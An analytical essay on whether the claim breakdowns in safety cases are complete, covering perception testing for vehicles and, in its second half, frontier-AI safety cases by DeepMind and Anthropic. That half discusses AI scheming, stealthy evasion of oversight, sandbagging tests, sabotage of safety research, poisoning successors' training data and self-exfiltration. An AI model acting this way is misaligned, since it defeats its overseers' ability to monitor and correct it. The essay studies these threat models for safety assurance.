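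Gannamaneni and colleagues could find the slice "women wearing hats", which anyone can understand, because hats were on their list of attributes. Their method can't find weaknesses outside the list. They also tried three methods that need no list and instead search the internal representations of the network or of another model for clusters of errors. The worst clusters had error rates of 43%, 62% and 92%, but people struggled to see what the pictures in each cluster had in common. Such clusters are of little use in a safety case, because no reviewer could tell which future cases a sub-claim about one would cover.

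Even slices with clear descriptions can be too numerous. *HiBug2* (2025) tested four detectors on cars and pedestrians from KITTI, a driving dataset from Karlsruhe, Germany. Using combinations of three attributes, it found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak slices per detector. These slices overlap heavily, since a picture with ten attributes belongs to 120 combinations of three. The detectors also had similar weaknesses, with their worst slices overlapping by 86% on average. A developer who installs a second detector as a backup should not assume that its errors are independent of the first's.

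### Dividing by operating condition

Safety cases for learned components more often divide claims by the conditions in the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system is meant for. Sometimes this gives a clean partition. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell et al., 2020) considers two model cars, one following the other. Each car is either moving or stationary, so the pair is always in exactly one of four operating modes.

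Conditions that affect perception are harder to divide into mutually exclusive sub-claims. Suppose the robot's developer makes one sub-claim about detecting pedestrians at night, one about fog and one about dark clothing. All three apply to a pedestrian in a black coat on a foggy night. The argument can still hold despite this overlap, but the tests may not cover the combination. If the night tests took place in clear weather and the fog tests by day, the developer has not tested detection on foggy nights.

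Combinations like this do change results. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, drove cars with automatic braking towards a pedestrian dummy at night, varying its clothing and the street lighting. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that the Subaru stopped in time in every run except the one that combined reflective strips on the clothing with 10 lux of light. It stopped for the strips in other light and for other clothing at 10 lux. A Mazda slowed less under brighter lighting when the dummy wore white. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in night tests by the American motoring association AAA, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. An engineer who sorted pedestrians by how easily human drivers see them would have put those in such clothing among the easy cases.

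To remove the overlap, the developer can cross the conditions, so that every combination of values has its own cell. Ten attributes with five values each give:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells

A million test images can fill at most 10.2% of the cells, and only if no two images share a cell. Real collections fill far fewer, because most images show ordinary people in ordinary weather and so fall into the same cells.

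Instead of covering every combination of values, testers can cover every pair. The ten attributes have only 1,125 possible pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen images can include them all, including reflective strips with 10 lux. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, this approach assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives an example involving three factors, which tests that only cover pairs could miss. In otherwise identical scenes, changing both a car and a pedestrian's trousers from blue to white made the detector miss the car. With both still white, a different type of car made it miss the pedestrian instead. There are 15,000 possible combinations of three values, and covering them all may still miss a failure that depends on four.

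EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, already asks developers to show that tests of a learned component cover its whole operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in), but does not specify how to measure coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing each condition into bands, treating each combination of bands as a cell, and removing cells that are impossible or harmless. The paper applies this to a system that helps aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending. With 100 bands for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time remaining, there are 6,144,000 cells, even before counting nine possible previous instructions. The database had 1.97 million rows, less than a third of the number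 of cells.

For the case study, Stefani and colleagues put all vertical speeds of the other aircraft into one band and did the same with the previous instructions, which leaves 192,000 cells. They cut the space by about 60% using the physics of the encounter. For example, two aircraft can't collide if they are far apart in altitude with only seconds left. The physical argument is sound within its limits. Merging bands is riskier because it assumes that the system behaves similarly throughout the merged band, and they warn that wide bands can hide dangerous gaps.

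### What a filled cell can hide

In their method, a cell counts as covered once it contains a single data point. They describe this as a precondition for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. A detector that misses 5% of the pedestrians in a cell will still pass a one-image test of that cell 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1%, a tester needs about 300 images from the cell without a miss. Doing this for all 9,765,625 cells would take about 2.9 billion images.

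Even 300 images may not be enough if the pedestrians in the cell differ in some way that the ten attributes leave out. Suppose the cell is for adults on foggy nights, one in 100 of whom carries an umbrella, and the detector misses everybody with an umbrella and almost nobody else. The miss rate for the cell is then about 1%, which might seem acceptable even though the detector fails for everyone with an umbrella. The rate will also rise on wet nights, when more people carry umbrellas.

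The same thing happens with larger groups. IIHS cites evidence that automatic braking reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but researchers found no such benefit on unlit roads at night, where the risk of death is highest.

EASA also asks that the data be representative, meaning that they follow the distribution of conditions expected in service. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), Stefani's group checks this one parameter at a time. A set of images could pass with the right shares of fog and darkness but no foggy nights. The group therefore adds a separate check for pairs of conditions, which would find that gap. It might still miss a gap that involves three conditions, such as having no images of people wearing reflective strips on foggy nights.

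### Splitting a crash rate: the ISCaP template

A cell with a 1% miss rate is more dangerous if the misses happen just in front of the robot. Salay and colleagues address this with the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template that connects a limit on crashes with test results for a detector. Its top claim is that the probability of reaching a crash caused by misperception, at any given moment of driving, is at most a limit γ. Four steps divide up that limit.

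The template first divides crashes by hazardous misperception pattern. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. One scenario is a car waiting to turn left, and the errors might be several frames in a row in which the detector misses an oncoming vehicle. If two patterns overlap, the author creates another for the overlap and removes it from the originals, much as the robot's developer did with the "both" cell. A residual part covers crashes that fit no pattern. Since the parts don't overlap, their limits add up:

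γ ≥ γ(residual) + γ(1) + … + γ(n)

The limit for each pattern is then a product:

γ(i) ≥ how often the scenario occurs × how often the errors occur in it × how often they then cause a crash

The guarantee of coverage enters here, as a fourth sub-claim beside these three. It states that in this scenario, a misperception can't cause a crash unless the listed errors occur:

P(crash | scenario, without the listed errors) = 0

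Without this guarantee, the product leaves out some of the crashes. If the pattern for the left turn lists missed vehicles but not wrong estimates of their speed, it doesn't cover a crash caused by a wrong estimate. Strictly, that crash belongs to the residual part. But the evidence that Salay and colleagues suggest for the residual is about missing scenarios, and the left turn is already a listed scenario, so in practice nobody would be looking for such a crash.

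Next, the author breaks down the error rate by perception condition, such as rain, low sun or a crowded street. The conditions must not overlap, and a catch-all called "nominal" covers every drive that meets none of the others. The error rate for the scenario is the average over the conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. Finally, the author calculates the probability of a dangerous sequence from the error rate for single frames, which testers can measure.

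### A worked example

Salay and colleagues applied the template to a laser-scanner detector in one scenario, in which a car approaches a stationary car at up to 40 kilometres an hour. They found that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds could be enough to cause a crash. The detector produces ten frames a second, so this is about five frames. The car's tracking software keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

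They treated crowded scenes as one perception condition and everything else as nominal, with these results from the KITTI data:

| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
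| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The weighted sum is:

0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ ≈ 9.98 × 10⁻⁵

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of this total, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their limit is high because they had only 67 test frames. The developer can see from the breakdown that collecting more crowded scenes would probably lower the estimate more than retraining the detector would.

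Salay and colleagues assumed one such approach every 500 metres and, to be cautious, that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. This gives a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, that would allow one crash in about 125 hours of driving from this pattern alone. A very small rate per frame can therefore mean an unacceptable rate per hour, though the true rate may be far lower than this limit.

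The calculation also treats the missed frames as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one in the first frame will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector never recognises 1 in 1,000 stationary cars, perhaps a low trailer or a vehicle under a tarpaulin. Dangerous sequences would then occur in at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. On a quiet street, those approaches would all be in the "nominal" part. Salay and colleagues suggest splitting that part in future, to separate ordinary drives from unusual ones that nobody has listed.

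### What could support the guarantee of coverage?

The guarantee is easy to support in the worked example because the example is narrow. Salay and colleagues considered only missed detections and assumed that the system perceives everything else about a detected car correctly. Under that assumption, only missed frames can interrupt the braking, and the physical analysis shows that missing fewer than 14 frames is harmless. A complete safety case would also have to cover wrong positions and speeds. The example leaves the residual limit unknown because it covers only one pattern.

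For real use, they suggest fault trees, failure analysis and simulation. Testers would simulate the scenario many times and examine every crash caused by misperception. A single crash without the listed errors would disprove the guarantee. If the listed errors appeared in all of 300 such crashes, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such crashes have another cause. This is good evidence, but only about the simulator, where the tarpaulin may never appear. It also doesn't show that the probability is exactly zero, so a careful author would replace the zero with a small allowance and add it to the total.

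The list of scenarios needs separate support. Salay and colleagues cite an American catalogue of the situations that precede crashes. It covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, and they suggest basing the residual on the other 0.6%. They note that this assumes crashes caused by human drivers are a guide to those caused by automated ones. The reflective strips give a reason to doubt that assumption, because they help human drivers and confuse some detectors.

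For perception conditions, they recommend CV-HAZOP, which applies guide words to each stage of computer vision, from the light source to image processing. This is more systematic than listing conditions such as bad weather from memory, but like the guide words for conventional software, it can't show that the list is complete.

A developer can also make the safety case depend less on the list. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) published templates for autonomous systems in which a safety monitor accompanies the learned component. The monitor has three guards, which watch the environment, the component's health and its behaviour. The argument needs its own side-claim that the three guards together are enough. For example, the robot's monitor might stop the robot whenever a simple distance sensor finds something close ahead, whether or not the detector has recognised a person. The person's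 clothing would then not matter, as long as the sensor still worked in fog.

### Stages, scenarios and insufficiencies

Published methods and standards offer other ways to divide the problem, and each makes a different list complete:

| Division | Parts | What the list exhausts | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Six stages of development | The steps from safety requirements to deployment | A kind of input that nobody considered at any stage |
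| ISO 21448, by scenario | Known or unknown, hazardous or not | Every scenario, as a matter of logic | What the unknown hazardous scenarios are |
| ISO 21448, by insufficiency, extended to AI by ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification and performance | Broad types of cause when nothing is broken | The particular causes |

AMLAS, a process from the University of York, has six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an early complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. Following the process helps a developer avoid skipping a step, but an omission at one stage carries over to later ones. Hawkins and colleagues define data as complete "with respect to a set of measurable dimensions" of the operating environment. If nobody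 lists clothing as a dimension, the data can meet this definition even if it includes no pedestrians in reflective jackets.

Omitting a data requirement can leave a gap in the training data unnoticed. For example, 93.6% of the training data for a model that predicts acute kidney failure came from men, which a requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed. The top of an AMLAS argument contains an explicit assumption that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption.

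ISO 21448 is a standard that covers harm caused by road vehicles when no part is faulty. As *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains, it sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. At any given time, each scenario belongs to exactly one group, but scenarios can change groups, as one did when the tests of reflective clothing moved it from "unknown" to "known". The unknown hazardous group matters most. By definition, nobody can list the scenarios in it, although developers can try to estimate how much of it remains.

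The standard also separates insufficiencies of specification, such as a rule that leaves too little distance to the car ahead, from insufficiencies of performance, such as a radar with too short a range. This distinction is less clear for learned components, because part of their specification is in the training data. If the data contain no reflective jackets, the resulting failure could count as either type.

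ISO/PAS 8800 extends this standard and ISO 26262, which deals with faults, to AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which it derives safety requirements for AI:

- the functions the system should perform
- safety requirements passed down from the vehicle
- the definition of the input space
- desirable properties of AI systems
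- safety analyses
- insufficiencies found in operation

The last source can correct omissions in the others, but only after the vehicle has met the problem on the road.

For a learned estimator of battery charge, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and ISO 26262 to the rest. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors. A self-driving car needs all three standards and a way to connect them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its components. It says nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and hand back control on request. ISCaP was an attempt to provide this step for perception.

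### How recent safety cases argue completeness

Work from 2025 and 2026 aims for completeness but offers few arguments that a particular list is complete. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) maintains that collecting the documents required by standards is no longer enough for automated vehicles, and notes that international rules make a safety argument a condition of approval. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which builds on Assurance 2.0, makes completeness its first research question and looks for a universal decomposition that covers the arguments and evidence across a system's life. Such a scheme could ensure that every safety case has a branch about perception in bad weather, but the case's author would still have to list the kinds of bad weather.

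*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. It asks instead that tests cover all the essential scenarios set out in the original design. This target is more realistic, but it makes the tests only as complete as the design.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) deliberately limits its argument about cars that use a language model to one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two controls. It finds that the measures in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for such cars.

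A fuller example concerns SimLingo, an experimental system that drives a simulated car from camera images and follows instructions in ordinary language. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) include among their main sub-claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. They support these with nine driving scenarios from a hazard analysis: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing.

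The nine scenarios overlap, because a car that overtakes usually also changes lanes and speeds up. Speeding up, holding a constant speed and slowing down nearly partition the time a car spends moving, but the other scenarios overlap with these three. The list also has gaps, since a stationary car whose passenger tells it to wait on a tram line doesn't clearly fit any of the nine. Yu and colleagues describe the scenarios as common ones and invite others to extend the patterns, but they don't argue that the list is complete.

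Dividing instructions into safe and dangerous is exhaustive only if someone can label every instruction in context. For example, "Take the next left" may be safe or dangerous depending on which of two turnings the passenger means. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions and deliberately misleading ones for later work.

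## How complete are the divisions in safety cases for frontier AI?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. People use the same model to write letters, fix software and look for security holes, so a developer can't list its operating conditions as it might for a pedestrian detector. Developers instead divide up the possible harms, first into broad areas of risk and then into the ways each kind of harm could occur.

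*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) developed the cyberattack branch of such an argument and only outlined the rest, because a full safety case for a frontier model did not yet seem feasible. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). In Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended goals, rests on eight numbered claims.

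The three start from different lists of risks. The DeepMind row gives the categories in the company's general safety framework, and the scheming case covers only the last of them.

| | Areas of risk | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 template | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; others left open | A model breaks into its developer's servers to escape (two areas) |
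| Google DeepMind | Misuse; machine-learning research; misalignment | A well-meaning model makes a disastrous mistake (no area) |
| Anthropic | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research; chemical and biological weapons | Criminals use a model to shut down hospitals across a country (no area) |

The reviewers point out that DeepMind's three categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned. A team that tests for each category separately may test for none of the four possible combinations. The framework also doesn't cover harm from mistakes or from several AI systems interacting, though DeepMind's researchers have written about both.

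The 2024 template addresses this problem with a side-claim that the breakdown of risk is adequate. This requires that the developer has identified every major area of risk, and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. The template suggests supporting the side-claim with assessments by third parties, including governments, or with a standard hazard analysis. It uses a qualitative limit, "no unacceptable risk", on the grounds that nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical one. This makes the requirement about combined risk hard to check, because nobody can add up risks described only as "acceptable" and compare the total with the limit for the whole system, as they could with numerical limits for each hazard.

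### Conventional and novel cyberattacks

The template divides the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into two sub-claims, one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Conventional attacks are reasonably well understood from past experience. Novel attacks are AI-enabled attacks that "do not resemble known attacks".

If "conventional" covers every attack that resembles a known one and "novel" covers the rest, the two sub-claims logically cover every AI-enabled attack. But resemblance comes in degrees. Suppose a criminal uses a model to telephone ten thousand companies at once, imitating each one's finance director and asking for an urgent payment. This resembles ordinary telephone fraud, but the scale and the convincing copies of familiar voices are new. Developers support the first sub-claim by testing a model's ability to carry out conventional attacks before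 release, and the second by watching for novel attacks afterwards. The team that designs the tests might leave out the calls as too new, while the team that watches for novel attacks might dismiss them as ordinary fraud.

A second possible gap is in the conventional branch. Under the template, the developer tests a selection of risk models rather than every known attack. Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. For example, an AI system might help someone with no technical training to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers that run a power grid, as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer picks the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with anything worse.

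This is a sensible way to shorten a list, and it replaces completeness with a different condition. For every attack x that is not on the list, there must be a listed attack y such that any system able to help with x could also help with y. A system that can't help with y then can't help with x either. The condition is easy to meet if attacks form a single scale of difficulty, because the list needs only the easiest one. But writing a persuasive email and finding a flaw in a program take different skills, so both have to be on the list. An AI model may also fail at something a human beginner finds easy and succeed at something experts find hard, so ranking attacks by how hard humans find them can mislead the developer about which ones to leave out.

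The template's measure of how much a model helps attackers also leaves out the number of attacks they can attempt. A model passes if it can't raise an attacker to the level of a more skilled class of attacker. But someone who remains a beginner and can make a thousand times as many attempts may do far more damage, and the test results would be the same.

For a risk model about software weaknesses, the developer tests separately whether the AI model can find weaknesses and whether it can exploit them. An attack needs both steps, but an attacker who can already do one needs help only with the other, so showing that the AI model is bad at one step is not enough. The sub-claims have to establish that it gives too little help with either step to enable an attack.

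Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the novel branch rests instead on evidence that the developer will notice a new type of attack, revise the safety case, and respond effectively. The argument about taking a system offline within seven days belongs to this branch. This half of the template leaves open the possibility of a novel attack and limits how long the danger lasts. It doesn't establish that the model is unable to do anything, although the template is presented as an inability argument. The sub-claim is therefore true only if the harm done before the response is acceptable.

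How much the division achieves therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, as the template acknowledges, and such a release needs more foresight. The split between conventional and novel attacks is just as exhaustive for a downloadable model, but the developer has lost its main way of supporting the sub-claim about novel attacks. It would have to predict those attacks, and the template introduced the category so that developers wouldn't have to.

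### DeepMind's argument from two missing abilities

Google DeepMind's scheming case concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested and what its developer can observe. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
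- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Write H for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "it has the stealth" and A for "it has the awareness":

H ⊃ (S ∧ A)
not (S ∧ A)
therefore, not H

The form is valid. If harm requires both abilities and the model doesn't have both, it can't cause the harm. The four possible combinations also make a partition:

| | Has the awareness | Lacks the awareness |
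|---|---|---|
| **Has the stealth** | Severe harm possible | Harmless, by the first premise |
| **Lacks the stealth** | Harmless, by the first premise | Harmless, by the first premise |

Every model belongs in exactly one cell. The second premise places Gemini 2.5 Pro outside the top left cell, and DeepMind supports this by testing the model on proxy tasks for the two abilities. The first premise, that the other three cells are harmless, is implicitly a completeness claim because it means that every route from scheming to severe harm requires both abilities. A route that requires only one would refute it, however badly the model did on the tests.

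The argument also depends on using the same thresholds in both premises. The reviewers use "basic" situational awareness to describe the first premise and "sufficient" situational awareness to describe the second. If "sufficient" meant a higher level than "basic", a model could fall between the two, with enough awareness to cause harm but too little to fail the safety test. The reviewers also found that the sources DeepMind cites support only the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that "basic" is the right threshold.

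The second premise is that the model lacks stealth or lacks awareness, so DeepMind could be wrong about one ability and still be right about the conclusion. With 90% confidence in each half, the doubt about the whole premise would be only 1% if the two were independent. Independence is doubtful, because a model with both abilities is the one best placed to recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. The two sets of results are therefore most likely to be wrong together when the model has both abilities, which is the only case in which the premise is false. The reviewers list the use of "or" among the argument's departures from the rules of CAE, along with undefined terms, missing side-claims and unresolved defeaters.

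They also praise the argument. It avoids the much harder task of proving that the model's goals are good, and DeepMind published its tests for others to use. The argument's structure is clear enough that a reader can quickly find the weak premise.

To support the stealth half of the first premise, DeepMind argues that human employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause it. The safety case describes its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph stating that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.

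The comparison has another weakness, which is that one model can do the work of thousands of employees. Suppose an act of sabotage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the normal checks. One employee who tries it will almost certainly fail. If a model makes 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

This assumes that the failed attempts look like ordinary mistakes. If the first one gives the model away, the number of copies hardly matters.

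### The reviewers' own list of pathways

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers couldn't tell if the company had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research. If it was research, some of their criticisms, such as that it lacked supporting engineering documents, count for less, but their criticisms of the case's logic apply either way.

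To test the first premise, the reviewers drew up their own list of risk pathways, the sequences of events by which a model used inside the company could cause severe harm. They brainstormed as a group and developed four pathways in detail. The list has two classes. In a precursor pathway, a model weakens the company's defences. In a harm-materialisation pathway, a model causes the harm directly. Each class has a version that involves misalignment and a version that doesn't:

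| | Through misalignment | Through human error or habit |
|---|---|---|
| **Precursor** | A model deliberately undermines safety measures | Staff come to rely too heavily on AI, and their checks become weaker |
| **Harm-materialisation** | A model acts on its own against its developer's wishes | People set unsafe limits, and a model operates within them |

The two classes are stages that can occur in the same incident, since a precursor can come before any of the direct harms and make it more likely or more severe. As with guide words, this overlap matters only when someone adds up probabilities.

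The items in the right-hand column go beyond DeepMind's argument. A model can get past oversight without stealth if people have stopped doing the checks. The reviewers conclude that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment. DeepMind could fairly answer that its case was only about scheming, but its top claim is much broader, and the reviewers had to infer the narrower scope. DeepMind had also left society to define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves. They chose a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

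### Two accidents as counterexamples

The reviewers also put forward two real events as counterexamples to the premise about stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use, which sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither event required exceptional skill at deception, because in both cases a change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

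Knight Capital doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition, because its loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold and nobody died. Calling it a near miss wouldn't show that severe harm happened, and it may not have been one. At the same rate, the loss would have passed $1 billion after about 98 minutes, but a firm losing $10 million a minute may run out of money first.

The CrowdStrike incident meets the definition of severe harm, and it contradicts the statement that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm. It is less clear whether it also shows that a scheming model could cause such harm without stealth. The people at CrowdStrike weren't trying to cause damage. Companies send out enormous numbers of updates, and very few have results like this, so an employee who wanted to repeat the disaster would have to find a change that was destructive but likely to pass the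 checks. That would take some skill and concealment, though perhaps not the highest level of either, because the saboteur would have to stay hidden only until the update went out. Google's controls may also be stricter than CrowdStrike's were.

So the example removes the support for DeepMind's premise but does not prove the premise false. The reviewers likewise conclude that the need for top human-level stealth "is not established". A stronger counterexample would be a case of deliberate sabotage above the threshold by someone of ordinary ability.

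If the need for stealth does fall away, the rest of the argument changes too. The first premise would say only that severe harm requires situational awareness:

H ⊃ A

To reach the same conclusion, DeepMind would now have to show that the model lacks situational awareness. Showing only that it lacks stealth would no longer be enough, because a model with awareness but no stealth would be in a dangerous cell instead of a harmless one.

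### The tree in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic divides misalignment risk much more finely. The quantity at the top of its argument is the expected catastrophic harm that Anthropic fails to mitigate, from misaligned behaviour by two models: Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one, used only inside the company, called Model 2. The divisions below it form a tree:

- Someone deliberately engineered the misalignment (Claim 8).
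- The misalignment arose naturally, and causes harm
  - through a pathway that is not on Anthropic's list (Claim 7), or
  - through one of eight listed pathways, as a result of
    - known misalignment (Claims 2 and 5),
    - unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (Claims 3 and 6), or
    - unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment (Claims 4 and 5).

Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment appears only in particular ones. For the three kinds at the bottom of the tree, the claims address up to three questions:

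| Kind of misalignment | How likely is it? | How much harm would it do? | Would Anthropic mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low expected harm overall (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Likely (Claim 5) |

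The second row has the weakest claim about mitigation, so it depends most on the misalignment being absent in the first place.

Claim 5 has its own subdivision, by where people use the model and whether the harm can be undone:

- 5.1: reversible threats from internal use, other than diffuse sandbagging
- 5.2: diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does deliberately poor safety research across many tasks
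- 5.3: irreversible threats from internal use
- 5.4: threats from external use

These four parts cover every case. All use is either internal or external, any threat from internal use is either reversible or not, and the one exception to the reversible group has its own part. The parts overlap, however, because the heading of 5.2 doesn't mention internal use. For example, diffuse sandbagging on a customer's safety research belongs to both 5.2 and 5.4. The argument is still valid, but two different standards of evidence apply to the same case, "likely to be mitigated" under 5.2 and only "somewhat likely" under 5.4.

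Some of the splits in the tree are exhaustive by logic, because one half is simply the negation of the other. The rest depend on where Anthropic draws a line:

| Split | What makes it exhaustive | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Listed or unlisted pathway | Logic | A listed type of sabotage in an unlisted kind of organisation |
| Known or unknown | Logic, given a date and a person who has to know | Misbehaviour in records that nobody has read |
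| Engineered or natural | Logic, if "natural" means "not deliberate" | A misaligned model corrupts the training of its successor |
| Pervasive or context-dependent | A definition of "wide range" | A model that misbehaves in a third of situations |
| Internal or external use | A definition of "internal" | A contractor who works on Anthropic's systems |
| Reversible or irreversible | A time limit and a cost limit | A hidden flaw that engineers could remove but don't find for a year |

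The distinction between known and unknown misalignment has already been hard to apply in a real case. When Anthropic published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident at AISI that involved Mythos 5. Any misbehaviour in those transcripts was on record but unknown to the people assessing the risk. It would have had to count as unknown misalignment on the day of publication and could have become known misalignment a week later, without any change in the model.

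One pathway on Anthropic's list, in which a model poisons the training data of future models, is hard to classify. It is a pathway for natural misalignment in an assessment of the current model, but a source of engineered misalignment in an assessment of its successor. The argument for Claim 8, that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, rests partly on people having little motive to create a catastrophically misaligned model. That reasoning fits human saboteurs better than a misaligned model trying to produce a successor like itself.

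The word "severe" needs more care than any of the splits. The tree covers severe unknown misalignment, both pervasive and context-dependent, but not unknown misalignment that is not severe. This omits nothing relevant if "severe" means "able to cause catastrophic harm", since the argument concerns only such harm, but it leaves a gap if "severe" describes how bad a model's intentions are. For example, a model with a mild preference for finishing work quickly could cut corners in a thousand safety experiments, and the combined effect might be serious.

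Branches can also depend on the same claim even when the division between them is clean. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. It has no branch of its own, but much of the tree relies on it, because Anthropic repeatedly argues that it would have seen signs of any problem. If Claim 1 is false, the reasoning about both kinds of unknown misalignment is weaker. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its limitations.

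Claim 3 shows the effect on a smaller scale. It has four sub-claims, which approach the same conclusion from different directions:

- Experience with earlier models makes unknown severe pervasive misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments in which Anthropic trained models to be misaligned make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these two models was somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

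Anthropic concludes "very unlikely" from two findings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely". This is a diversity argument, so its strength depends on whether the findings can fail separately. The first and last findings both assume that Anthropic would have noticed misbehaviour, so they would fail together if Claim 1 were false.

### Is the threat modelling sufficient?

Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is the side-claim about completeness. It is stated explicitly and numbered, which makes it easier to challenge than DeepMind's first premise. In practice it means that pathways outside the list add little risk, so a few rare or minor omissions would not make it false.

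Anthropic's eight pathways are:

1. diffuse sandbagging on safety research
2. targeted sabotage of safety research
3. hidden flaws in code that help future misaligned models
4. poisoned training data for future models
5. a model copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
6. a model running undetected inside the company for a long time
7. sabotage of research at other AI developers
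8. interference with decisions in major governments

Several of these can happen together. A model might hide a flaw in the company's code (3) to run undetected (6) and then copy itself elsewhere (5). Adding up the risk from all eight would require a rule for deciding where such a sequence belongs.

The eight pathways may leave out some of the harms that the DeepMind reviewers had in mind, which included attacks on critical national infrastructure and disruption of the financial system. Pathways 7 and 8 cover other AI developers and governments, but none of the eight mentions a bank, an electricity company or a hospital, all of which may give a model access to important systems. The comparison is imperfect, because the reviewers were considering a different company and listed consequences as well as routes. Anthropic might also answer that a model would have to get past the same monitoring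 as in pathways 5 and 6 before it could do serious damage in a bank. That may be right for a model that has escaped, but it doesn't obviously apply to one that the bank itself has installed.

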